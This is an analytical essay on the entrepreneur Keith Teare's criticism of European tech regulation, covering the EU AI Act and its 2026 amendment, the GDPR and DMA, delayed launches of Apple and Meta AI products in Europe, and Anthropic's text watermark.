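# Keith Teare's critique of the EU AI Act and European tech regulation

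## Keith Teare, his newsletter and the European laws he criticises

Keith Teare, a British-born technology entrepreneur in Palo Alto, California, argues that European regulation and the cautious culture behind it keep AI products out of Europe, making the continent poorer and less relevant. He made this argument in February 2025 on *Keen On America*, where he and the podcaster Andrew Keen (2025) discuss the week's technology news.

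Teare has been starting companies since the early 1980s. VoiceAmerica's short biography, *Keith Teare*, says two of them reached valuations above $1 billion. He co-founded the first, Easynet, in 1994, and it was one of Europe's first internet service providers. The second, RealNames, let people find websites by typing ordinary words in their own language, and closed in 2002. From 2005 he ran Archimedes Labs, an incubator for start-ups. His partner at the time, Michael Arrington, founded the technology news site TechCrunch that year, and Teare says he supported the site in its early period.

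His politics began on the left. He campaigned against racism in Britain from 1979 to 1996. He wrote *Under Siege* (1988), a book on racist violence, under a pen name because far-right groups were targeting activists. When Keen reminded him on air of his "background in left-wing communist activism", Teare did not dispute it but said he no longer likes such labels.

Today he runs SignalRank, which uses algorithms to choose start-ups for investment at Series B, usually the second large round of venture funding. According to his Product Hunt profile, he hopes to take the company public so that ordinary investors can share in the growth of private firms. PropInsider (2025) lists Together AI and the AI recruitment platform Mercor among its holdings. Teare therefore stands to gain when AI companies grow quickly, and a more open European market would presumably help them. This financial interest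 doesn't make his facts wrong, but it is a reason to check them.

### The newsletter and the podcast

*That Was The Week* is mostly other people's writing. A typical issue opens with an editorial by Teare, followed by his selection of essays, a video, AI stories, general news, a start-up and a post from X. In a standing notice to new readers, printed for example in *Hating the Future*, he warns that the selections "often include things I entirely disagree with". He gives his own view in the editorial and the weekly video.

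A reader who ignored the notice could badly misjudge Teare's views in the same issue, from May 2024. Its lead essay was a TechCrunch article calling an Apple advertisement disgusting, but Teare's editorial defended the advertisement. This mistake is harder to notice on Europe, because the selections often sound like him. An issue from March 2024 carried another author's essay entitled "Apple EU Fine is Bonkers". Teare may well have agreed with every word of it, but only the editorial or the video can establish what he thought.

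The podcast also needs care as a source, because some episodes have a full transcript and others only a summary by Keen, who often disagrees with Teare. The February 2025 episode has both, so they can be compared. Much of it concerned a speech in Paris by the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, who had told Europeans to think about AI's opportunities before its safety. Keen's summary says the speech prompted European regulators to pull back on some restrictions. In the transcript, when Keen made a similar point, Teare said he "wouldn't give too much credit just to the speech" and called it a symptom of a wider change of mood. The difference is small, but it matters because Teare's argument about Europe needs to be precise about cause and effect.

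That comparison is impossible where only a summary survives. In Keen's account of an August 2024 episode about whether Europe was dying, Teare suggested that the regulatory state had killed innovation on the continent, but "killed" could be either man's word. Transcripts are better evidence, though they contain errors. The one from February 2025 has "Single Rank" for SignalRank. In 2026, Keen reported in *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!* that Teare had presented the previous week's show without him, using an AI imitation of Keen, so the remarks attributed to Keen in that episode are not his own.

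### The laws behind the "regulatory layers"

In the February 2025 conversation, Teare blamed "various regulatory layers" for keeping American AI out of Europe but didn't name the laws. His target is wider than AI law. According to another of Keen's summaries, he argues that the EU's treatment of Apple and Google will make Europe irrelevant. Lawyers also group these rules together. *Digital autofocus* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, lists the AI Act with the GDPR, the DMA and half a dozen others as one "digital rulebook", and criticises their overlapping scopes and inconsistent definitions. But the laws do different things, and a company may hold back a product because of one and not the others.

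The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires any organisation that uses personal data to have a legal ground, and restricts the reuse of data collected for another purpose. It affects AI developers when they train models on what users have written or build assistants that read users' messages.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to the largest platforms, such as Apple's and Google's. It requires them to open parts of their services to competitors, for instance by allowing rival app stores on a phone.

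The AI Act is the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission says the vast majority of systems used in the EU, such as spam filters and AI in video games, fall into the lowest category, which carries no duties under the Act. The rest of the law has four main parts.

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. The Commission lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, "social scoring" of citizens, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping photographs from the internet to build facial recognition databases.

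The heaviest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. A system can qualify if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive areas including hiring, credit, education, policing and border control. It can also qualify if it is a safety component of a product that already has its own EU safety law, such as a lift or a toy (Annex I). For example, before a firm puts software for sorting job applications on the market, it will have to assess and reduce the risks, check the quality of the data, make the system log its activity, write detailed technical documentation, give clear information to the employers who use it, provide for human oversight, and reach a high standard of accuracy and cybersecurity. Afterwards, it must monitor the system in use and report serious incidents.

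Transparency duties are much lighter. Companies must tell users when they are talking to a machine, label deepfakes, and mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the developer's basic duties, which are to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and limit large-scale risks, including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The law presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

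These duties start at different times. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for the original schedule, from the Commission's older *EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans; staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
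| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Ninth ban: sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
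| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's AI Office and the national authorities did not begin enforcing the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

On 15 February 2025, Teare told Keen that most American AI developments were not even launching in Europe. The AI Act had begun to apply only thirteen days earlier, with a set of bans and a duty to train staff, and its rules for general-purpose models were more than five months away. The Act's duties therefore can't by themselves explain much of what had happened up to then. Companies may have held back in anticipation of them, or the obstacle may have been the GDPR or the DMA, which were already binding. Teare's claim needs more support if "regulation" means only the AI Act, but the timing does little to weaken it if the word covers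 the whole rulebook.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The high-risk duties, which most resemble the approval process that Teare complains about, have not yet begun. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them by sixteen months, to December 2027, for systems in the listed areas, and by a year, to August 2028, for those in regulated products. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, negotiators agreed on it in May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to begin.

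The official reason was that preparations were running late. Companies can show that they comply with the high-risk rules by following technical standards, which the European Commission had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write by August 2025. The two bodies missed the deadline, and many countries were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the law. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators concede that these delays made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Critics of European regulation can fairly quote that, but the admission is narrow, since the legislators blame late preparation and insist that the level of protection should stay the same.

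For some companies, the reprieve lasts beyond the dates when the rules begin. A high-risk system whose type and model is already on the market by then can stay there without meeting the rules, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption probably doesn't help software much, because developers revise it constantly.

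The Omnibus left the first eight bans, the rules for general-purpose models and most of the transparency duties in force, and the GDPR still applies alongside them. It loosened some requirements. Companies must still support AI literacy among their staff but need not guarantee a particular level, more medium-sized firms may use simplified documentation, and AI in machinery now comes mainly under the separate law on machines. The Omnibus also made the law stricter by adding a ninth ban and giving the AI Office new powers over the systems it supervises. These include periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate or comply.

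The law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She argues that the AI Act's faults lie in its design and that new dates don't fix them. The unfinished standards are supposed to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that works in one may be nearly useless in another. A company that couldn't comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it in 2027. Few of the outside bodies that assess products are competent to do so under several EU laws at once, and only a handful of leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold. The "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under official supervision, protect them from fines but not from liability for harm, which gives them little incentive to take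 part.

This seems right about the high-risk rules but too harsh on the Omnibus as a whole. Raposo herself praises the ninth ban, and the change for machinery is substantive. Her objections are also far more specific than anything in Teare's February 2025 remarks, and they shouldn't be credited to him. Both worry that Europe could regulate itself out of an AI industry. Raposo adds that complicated rules favour companies with the lawyers, money and time to deal with them, which would make large American firms better placed than European start-ups.

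Digital rights campaigners, by contrast, criticise the Omnibus for weakening the AI Act. In *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch calls it deregulation in the name of simplification, and objects that the EU reopened the Act before some of its most important safeguards had started to apply.

The law firm Noerr's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) is closer to Raposo. It finds few changes in the AI amendment and hopes for more from a second proposal, which the Commission published on the same day in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *The Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that this second proposal would revise European data law, including the GDPR. In June 2026, when the AI amendment was almost finished, the negotiators had still not agreed on the data proposal.

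## Teare's argument about Europe and the United States

Teare's fullest statement of his case against European regulation is a few minutes of talk in the February 2025 episode of Keen On America (2025), and it comes in pieces, between exchanges about Elon Musk and humanoid robots. Put in order, the pieces make roughly this argument:

1. Europeans discuss AI mainly as a danger that they must control. (Teare states this.)
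2. As a result, an AI product has to pass through several layers of regulation before Europeans can use it. This slows everything down, and most American AI products don't launch in Europe at all. (Teare states this.)
3. An economy that gets new technology late, or never, grows more slowly. (Partly supplied. Teare credits Vance's side with the belief that technological innovation and GDP are correlated, and he plainly shares it, but he doesn't say that late products have cost Europe growth.)
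4. Economic growth and social good go together. (Teare states this.)
5. So regulation that aims to protect Europeans makes them worse off. (Supplied, though Teare praised Vance for telling Europe's regulators how "self-destructive" their approach was.)

Only the conduct of companies can show whether step 2 is true. The argument depends mostly on step 3, and Teare's one piece of evidence for it is the income gap. He put European GDP per person at "as low as $35,000 a year" and American at $85,000. Even if those figures were right, they would be a poor guide to the cost of missing AI products, because by his own account Europe had been doing badly for a decade, since about 2015. That was three years before the GDPR applied and seven before ChatGPT came out. The gap might still be evidence against the cautious culture that Teare sees behind the laws, but in that case the laws are more a symptom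 than a cause, and repealing them might not change much.

Teare's left-wing past shows in step 4. When Keen asked how a man of the left had ended up on Vance's side, Teare called Vance "an economic progressive" because Vance wants the economy to grow. Keen replied that by this standard everyone is a progressive, and Teare answered that few politicians can actually deliver growth. In another episode of Keen On America, Teare made the same appeal directly to the left, urging progressives to become "yes people" on technology. He argued that their habit of saying no was handing the future to Donald Trump's supporters.

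Step 4 is reasonable as a generalisation, since richer countries do tend to have healthier and better educated people. But the AI Act deals with particular harms, such as faulty software that rejects a qualified job applicant, and a higher average income does not help that applicant. To get from step 4 to step 5, Teare would also have to show that the growth Europe loses is worth more than the harm its rules prevent, and he estimates neither.

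In *Who Gets to Tell the AI Story?*, Teare (2026) complained of a "doom industry (selling fear)" but accepted that AI brings some real security risks, which he called concrete and addressable. He objects to the assumption that ordinary people need somebody to interpret AI for them, which he also finds in the publicity of AI companies and investors. His position leaves room for some regulation, but in the February 2025 conversation he named no European rule that he would keep.

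### From Apple's fines to European "irrelevance"

The argument took some time to reach this form. An episode from May 2023 compared regulating AI to King Canute, who in the popular legend ordered the tide to stop. That comparison implies that regulation is futile, whereas Teare complained in 2025 that European regulation is all too effective. Both can be true if regulators cannot stop a technology in general but can keep it out of their own territory. By July 2023 the newsletter was covering Europe's decline. Chartable (2023), a podcast directory, lists an issue from the start of that month with an essay headed "Europe has fallen behind America and the gap is growing". Teare selected the essay but did not write it, and his own editorial that week was about venture capital.

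In March 2024 the dispute was over Apple, which the European Commission had just fined €1.8 billion for restricting music-streaming apps such as Spotify. Keen called the dispute a war, but by Keen's account on Keen On America, Teare remained cheerful and still believed that history was moving away from government power.

By the end of the month, Teare was talking about Apple leaving. In Keen On's *Is Apple about to pull out of the European Union*, Keen says Teare thought the EU was becoming "increasingly autocratic" towards large American companies. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was supposedly working out that fines had made the European business unprofitable. The 29 March 2024 issue of That Was The Week, *Data Driven Investing*, included articles on the dispute.

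Unlike the mechanism in step 2, which delays products, fines make a market less worth having. This reasoning has some merit. Apple would owe a past fine even if it left, but future fines are a reason to leave. Under the DMA, the Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, so a firm that earns only a small part of its income in Europe could in principle lose more there than it makes. Still, Apple had a much cheaper option than withdrawing from the whole EU. It could keep selling the phone and hold back the features that caused legal trouble. If companies choose that option, Teare's prediction about Apple is wrong, but his complaint about missing products still holds.

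In August 2024, after two weeks at the Paris Olympics and the London theatre, Teare published an editorial in which he asked, "Is Europe Dying?" The AI Act had become law that month, but Keen doesn't mention it in his summary of the editorial. According to that summary, Teare blamed the regulatory state as a whole.

No known editorial by Teare is about the AI Act itself, and it is unclear whether he has written about the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, and Teare's editorial two days later was titled "Ban Foreigners Owning Key Assets?" Readers can therefore only infer his opinion of the Act's specific rules.

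Teare's bleakest forecast, that Europe will become irrelevant, comes from an episode of Keen On America about whether Europe was about to become the world's third tech superpower, after the United States and China. He thought it was not, and that the Commission's attempts to regulate American companies, especially Apple, would drive innovation away. The episode is probably from early 2025, judging by its talk of Europe's new military independence from Washington.

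Keen disagreed. He accepted that Europe would probably never have a Google or a Tencent, but he expected that as it became independent of the United States, first militarily and then economically, European technology companies would emerge that could compete with American and Chinese ones. The two men also discussed whether Europe might end up with state-subsidised alternatives. The analogy with defence is only partly convincing, because a government can decide to buy European weapons but can't make people prefer a European phone or chatbot. Governments do buy a great deal of software and computing, however, so Keen's forecast is more plausible for products that public bodies buy than for those that consumers choose. It is also a long-term forecast, so Teare could be right for many years before it came true.

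### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance told leaders at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Some European commentators agreed, including the columnist Matthew Lynn, who called him "absolutely right" in *Vance is right, Europe is smothering AI* and advised Europe's leaders to listen.

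Teare called Vance's speech "a breath of fresh air", but told Keen that it contained nothing new for Americans. He said it was refreshing only because Vance had delivered it in Europe, to the people who were doing the regulating.

Keen then asked why an "America First" politician would want Europe to have strong AI companies. Teare answered that Vance didn't expect it to have any. He said Vance wanted an open European market so that American firms could sell there and the money would flow back to the United States, as it had with Amazon and Google. Teare called Vance's speech "an economic speech masquerading as a policy speech".

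This limits what openness could do for Europe, though it doesn't refute the case for openness, since a salesman can be right about his product. If Teare is right that no European company could compete in an open market, Europeans would gain as users of American AI but not as makers of their own. That gain might still be large. A German machine-tool firm that designs parts faster with an American model is more productive. Openness would then make Europe richer, but it's hard to see how it would make Europe more relevant, if relevance means having technology companies that matter. Teare tends to present poverty and irrelevance as one problem that openness would solve, but on his own reading of Vance, it would help only with poverty.

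Albert Wenger, a partner at the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures, wrote that the only good point in the speech was its pushback against "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has bent the rules to its own advantage. Otherwise, he thought people who praised the speech were mistaking "jingoism and wishful thinking" for global leadership. Keen assumed that Teare would disagree, but Teare said, "I do agree with him." Teare had wanted to take a positive view of Vance's optimism in a European setting, but he called the American framing "entirely jingoistic" and said AI was global and belonged to humanity.

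### The AI Liability Directive

Keen suggested on air that the speech was already changing policy. He cited the EU dropping its AI Liability Directive, Britain renaming its AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI removing its commitments on diversity. Only the first of these concerns EU law. Keen seems to have been reading from Teare's editorial, in which Teare had called the aftermath "remarkable and telling". Teare had also said earlier in the conversation that regulators were adjusting their policies in response to the speech, so he was partly correcting himself when he later warned against giving it too much credit.

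He was right to do so. The AI Liability Directive was separate from the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems sue for compensation. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise.

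The Commission announced its plan to withdraw the proposal in its 2025 work programme, adopted on 11 February, the day Vance spoke, saying it foresaw no agreement on the text. Officials prepare a work programme over months, so his speech could hardly have prompted the withdrawal. Pressure from Washington in the preceding months may have had some influence, as may a wider European worry about competitiveness. That would fit what Teare called a change in the "zeitgeist". Keen doubted there had been such a change. He pointed out that Teare was speaking from Palo Alto, where enthusiasm for technology had always been the prevailing mood, and that universities and publishers felt differently.

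The withdrawal does little to support Teare's argument. The directive dealt with lawsuits after something had gone wrong, so abandoning it removed none of the layers a product must pass through before launch.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, has argued that the United States is arriving at similar protections through its courts and state laws. If so, the two systems differ more in when they protect people than in how much. An American company can launch first and face a lawsuit later, whereas a European rule may require compliance work before launch. Virkkunen's point therefore doesn't refute step 2 of Teare's argument, which is about delay. It does more to weaken the contrast between a Europe that regulates and an America that doesn't. Yet the Commission gave up the proposal that most resembled the American approach.

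### "America is the next Europe"

Teare relies on that contrast less than his praise for Vance might suggest. In the same conversation he told Keen that "America is the next Europe" and "China is the next America." He said that America was being so assertive because it was weak. In his view, its army was strong but its economy was declining relative to China's, and its tariffs and hostility to China were signs of this.

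He had been moving towards this view for some time. In an April 2024 editorial for That Was The Week, *When is a Bubble Not a Bubble?*, he contrasted China's talk of building the future through innovation with an American debate focused on regulation, the dangers of social media, immigration and guns, along with "a lot of pessimism around technology and science". He made an exception for Silicon Valley. That August, when he warned about Europe, he added that America was not far behind. In the episode on the third superpower, he said the centre of world innovation had already moved to China, and that this would be the story of the next thirty years.

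Teare uses "Europe" to mean partly a place and partly a condition that other countries can develop. This makes his argument more interesting but harder to test. If Americans were already so pessimistic about technology in 2024, this can't have done much harm to the growth he celebrated ten months later. He could reply that the damage takes years to appear, or that Silicon Valley's confidence outweighs pessimism elsewhere.

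China is a bigger problem for Teare's argument. Since August 2023, its government has required companies to put many public chatbots through a security assessment and register their algorithms. That is much closer to an approval layer than most of what the AI Act contains. Teare had reason to know it was coming, because Chartable lists an article on China's planned AI restrictions among his selections for April 2023. If China can be the new centre of innovation under such rules, approval before launch isn't enough on its own to hold a country back. The purpose of the rules, their speed and the state's support for the industry must matter too.

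For years, Teare's main American target was Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. In July 2023 he published an editorial titled "Khan and Gensler Should Be Fired", which also criticized Gary Gensler, then head of the financial markets regulator. When the Department of Justice sued Apple in March 2024 for abusing a monopoly in smartphones, he responded with *DOJ - Shame on Us*.

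This is the most detailed legal argument in his editorials on regulation. As a scholar in 2017, Khan had written that American competition law focused too narrowly on consumer welfare, defined as short-term prices, and so missed other ways a platform such as Amazon could gain power. Teare took this as close to an admission that these companies weren't breaking the law, since it had to be reinterpreted before it could apply to them. He added that being a monopoly is not a crime, and quoted the technology writer Jason Snell on how the government measured Apple's market share. According to Snell, Apple sold about 60 percent of American smartphones. To get a more impressive figure, the government had defined a narrower market of "performance smartphones", where Apple had about 70 percent, and had also combined Apple with Samsung to reach 90 percent of revenue.

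Snell's doubts about the arithmetic are fair. But in the same passage he explained that some conduct that is legal for an ordinary company is illegal for a monopolist, and that attempting to create a monopoly is also illegal. Teare did not address this and concluded that the complaint was "a political, not a criminal, decision". It was a civil suit, which did not require proof that Apple had committed a crime.

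The objection also doesn't apply to Europe. In the American case, Teare accused officials of stretching an old law to cover companies it didn't fit. In Europe, legislators wrote new laws for the purpose, and an official who enforces the DMA against Apple is doing what the law requires. Teare told Keen that the main threat to democracy was "unelected bureaucrats blocking progress". Whether or not that describes Washington, an elected parliament and the ministers of elected governments passed the AI Act. In Europe, he disagrees with the laws themselves, and with the voters and politicians who want them.

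By 2026 Teare was criticising a new policy in the United States. The Commerce Department had told OpenAI and Anthropic that they needed its approval for which customers could buy their most advanced models, though the arrangement was supposedly voluntary for the time being. Teare blamed the companies as well as the government. He wrote that they had "invited the government into the room", and that it was now behaving as if it owned "the door, the guest list, the schedule, and the product roadmap". According to Keen's summary of the editorial, the heads of the two companies, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had spent more than a year raising false alarms about their own technology in the hope that regulation would keep out competitors.

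This is regulatory capture in the strict sense, the one thing Wenger had praised Vance for opposing. Teare may or may not be right about the motives. Established companies can gain from complicated rules, as Raposo observed. But a company can also profit from a correct warning, so evidence about motives doesn't show that the dangers are imaginary. To support the charge of crying wolf, Teare would need to show that the models can't do what their makers fear.

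Teare was at least consistent about the policy. He had complained for years about officials who stand between AI products and the people who want to use them, and he criticized American officials too. The Commerce Department's arrangement goes further than the AI Act in one respect, since the Act doesn't require a government to approve each buyer. The arrangement also complicates his explanation of why American AI fails to reach Europe, because if the department turned down a European customer, the US government would be responsible for keeping the product out.

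## Evidence from products and companies

Teare said in February 2025 that most American AI developments were not even launching in Europe. He was wrong about the leading chatbots. Europeans could already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and two weeks earlier OpenAI had released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, to Europeans and Americans on the same day. He was closer to the truth about the assistants that large companies had built into phones and social networks, several of which were late or missing in Europe.

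| Product | United States | EU | Law the company blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram | September 2023 | March 2025, text chat only | GDPR |
| GPT-4o, a model for ChatGPT | 13 May 2024 | Same day | None |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | DMA |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | No particular law |
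| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Same day | None |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | In beta, autumn 2026 | Still withheld in early November 2026 | DMA |
| Siri AI on Macs | With macOS 27 | With macOS 27 | None |

We can't use these cases to estimate what percentage of products companies hold back from Europe, because they are not a fair sample. A company that holds a product back usually explains why, and newspapers report it. They rarely report that a chatbot update reached Europe and the United States on the same day.

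### Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence is Apple's set of AI features for writing, images and its voice assistant, Siri. On 21 June 2024 Apple said it would withhold the features from the EU that year, along with two functions for sharing and controlling screens, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch* (2024). Apple blamed "regulatory uncertainties brought about by the Digital Markets Act" in a statement reproduced in Macfarlanes' *Digital Markets Act casts uncertainty over EU launch of Apple Intelligence*. It was worried about interoperability, the duty to give competitors' products the same access to the phone's functions as its own products have.

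Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's head of competition policy, called Apple's statement about legal uncertainty a "stunning, open declaration" that the company knew its AI was "another way of disabling competition". She read a lot into the statement, but she was entitled to point out that Apple had chosen to withhold the features rather than open them to rivals.

Some Europeans got Apple Intelligence sooner than Apple had first suggested. In August, Meyer reported in *Some European users will get access to Apple Intelligence after all* (2024) that Apple would offer it on Macs. European iPhones got it on 31 March 2025, six weeks after Teare's remark and five months after American iPhones. The same update added support for French, German, Italian and Spanish, so for many Europeans the DMA delayed only an English version they might not have used.

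### Siri AI

The dispute over Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that Apple presented on 8 June 2026, is more serious. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that it had no date for bringing the assistant to European iPhones and iPads. It said regulators wanted any virtual assistant to be able to read and send messages, make purchases and operate other apps from the day Siri AI launched. Attackers can hijack such assistants, so Apple had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to give rivals safer access to the same functions. Apple proposed launching Siri AI at once and phasing in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

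Markeviciute's *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson's reply that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that Apple had simply asked for an exemption. The two accounts may well describe the same proposal. If Siri AI had launched first and competitors had gained access over the next 18 months, Apple would have been exempt from part of its duty for up to a year and a half, which is a long head start in AI.

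The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* takes the same position in general terms. The DMA doesn't forbid a large platform to introduce a product, and the company decides whether to do so. This is legally correct, but the DMA's conditions can still keep a product out if meeting them costs more than the company is willing to pay. The spokesperson compared the Commission to a police officer enforcing a speed limit. Markeviciute objects that drivers know the limit in advance, whereas the Commission judges each solution a platform proposes as it comes. That criticism is fair, and it explains why a company might wait for a ruling before it launches.

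The Mac is the best evidence that the DMA was what kept Siri AI off European iPhones. Siri AI was due on European Macs with macOS 27 because the DMA's platform rules don't cover macOS, as Lefebvre explains in *Siri AI en Europe* (2026). The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Macs as much as to iPhones, so if either had been the obstacle, Apple would have had to withhold Siri AI from both.

Apple's plan to release Siri AI on European Macs is weaker evidence of its motives. A company that couldn't comply would withhold the assistant only where the DMA applied, and so would a company that wanted to turn its customers against the DMA. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, suspects that Apple is putting pressure on the Commission, according to van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026). The German technology site mobiFlip offers a third explanation in *Apple und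 Siri AI in der EU* (2026), that Siri AI wasn't finished and the EU was convenient to blame. The lack of a German version gives this some support, but the planned Mac release counts against it.

MobiFlip also points out that Google offers its Gemini assistant in Europe, though without some extras. Google is subject to the DMA too, and the Commission has opened proceedings to specify how rival assistants should get the same access to Android phones that Gemini has. So a large platform can launch first and argue about access later, although those proceedings may give Apple a reason to settle the terms before launching.

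By early November, Apple was describing its cooperation with the EU as constructive, and mobiFlip guessed that Siri AI would arrive in spring 2027. Gurman had thought the delay would be about five months at best.

Teare can cite Siri AI as evidence for his critique, because European iPhone owners are missing a major American product that they would probably have without the DMA. But the Commission is withholding its approval in order to open the iPhone to other assistants, and many of the most likely candidates, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are American. If Apple agrees, the DMA will have given several other American products a better position in Europe than they have in the United States.

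### Delays under the GDPR

The GDPR has caused delays of a different kind. In June 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin, asked it to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts. The request covered only the training, but Meta also postponed the European launch of Meta AI, saying that without those posts it could offer only a second-rate assistant. It launched the assistant in Europe in March 2025 with a model it hadn't trained on the posts.

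Google's chatbot Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, fits Teare's description better. Google released it in the US in March 2023 and planned to bring it to the EU that June. It delayed the EU launch until July, about a month later than planned, because the Irish regulator said it hadn't received enough information about privacy.

### What the AI Act could have delayed

The AI Act is a poor explanation for any of these delays. It entered into force in August 2024, as Kaminski and Selbst note in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2026). Apple and Meta had already announced that they were holding back. The few duties that applied when Teare spoke had nothing to do with a writing assistant or a chatbot in WhatsApp.

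Fear of the AI Act's later duties is unlikely to have delayed Sora or Apple's and Meta's assistants in the EU, because the companies launched them there as those duties were approaching. OpenAI opened Sora to Europeans in February 2025, and Apple and Meta brought their assistants to the EU a month later, a few months before the rules for general-purpose models began and long before the transparency duties. Sora is the most likely exception, since OpenAI blamed no particular law for its delay and the Act would later require marks on generated video.

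The Siri AI delay is the only one in the table that overlaps with the transparency duties, and the Mac release rules them out as the main cause. The "regulatory layers" in Teare's complaint were therefore real in some cases, but they were the DMA and the GDPR rather than the AI Act.

### Anthropic's watermark

The AI Act has changed at least one major American product without keeping it out of Europe. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its future Claude models would put a hidden statistical mark in the text they write. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives compliance with the Act as the reason. In July the company had become one of about 190 signatories to the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content.

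A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Often several words would work equally well, such as "grey" and "overcast" for a cold day, and the software picks one using a random number. The watermark replaces that random number with one determined by a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the choices it would have produced, and estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing the text. Short passages contain too few choices for a confident answer. Code carries less of the watermark than prose because it often has to be exact.

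Anthropic uses a version of a watermarking method from Google DeepMind, which tested it on some Gemini traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings. The watermark doesn't identify the user.

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the law is aimed at the wrong problem. In his Techdirt article *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), he argues that deepfakes haven't fooled people on the scale legislators feared, but many people have become hostile to any use of AI. The watermark gives those people a way to accuse writers, and it shows only whether AI was used, not how. Masnick uses AI to review and edit his articles but not to write them, and he worries that people who work like this will be falsely accused of cheating.

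He adds that Anthropic went further than it had to. The code of practice exempts text that a model has only corrected or translated, yet Anthropic watermarks that text too. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) also warns that a proofread text may test positive. Anthropic answers that the watermark attaches only to words Claude chooses, so a text with a few corrected commas will rarely contain enough of the watermark to detect.

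That is a good answer for proofreading but not for translation, where Claude chooses every word. If a Polish researcher writes a paper herself and has Claude translate it into English, the translation will contain as much of the watermark as a text Claude wrote from scratch. Masnick's worry is most justified for people like her, and Europe, with its 24 official languages, has many of them.

The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) describes another oddity in the Act, which lets a publisher print an article written entirely by AI without a label if a named person takes responsibility for it. The unlabelled article could still carry a hidden watermark for software to detect, which makes the rule less odd, because the Act treats that watermark and the visible label for readers as separate duties.

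Anthropic is applying the watermark worldwide because, it says, it doesn't yet have a "durable way to scope it by region". Masnick doubts this, since websites routinely treat visitors differently by country. His objection is reasonable for people who use Claude directly, but readers are harder to locate when another company builds Claude into a product it sells in many countries. Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason, though. According to Axios, OpenAI has so far concentrated on marking images and audio, so the law evidently left companies some room to decide how to comply.

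The worldwide release of the watermark matters more to Teare's argument than the quality of the rule. A European law changed what a leading American company sells to Americans, which counts against his prediction that regulation will make Europe irrelevant. The watermark also can't put Europe behind, because everyone gets it. Even if Masnick is right about all its drawbacks, they affect American writers as well as European ones.

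### Companies that leave

Regulation might also drive away the people who would build AI in Europe, and Fredrik Erixon, director of the Brussels think tank ECIPE, says this is happening. In *Europe's AI overregulation*, Erixon (2026) reports that he has kept a tally since the spring of 2024 of European AI companies that left because of the AI Act, and that it had reached 74 by March 2026. After he mentioned the figure at an event, an audience member from the German technology scene asked his own network of European start-ups and counted 136 that had left in the previous 18 months. Erixon says these companies moved everything, including their developers, not just their registered address.

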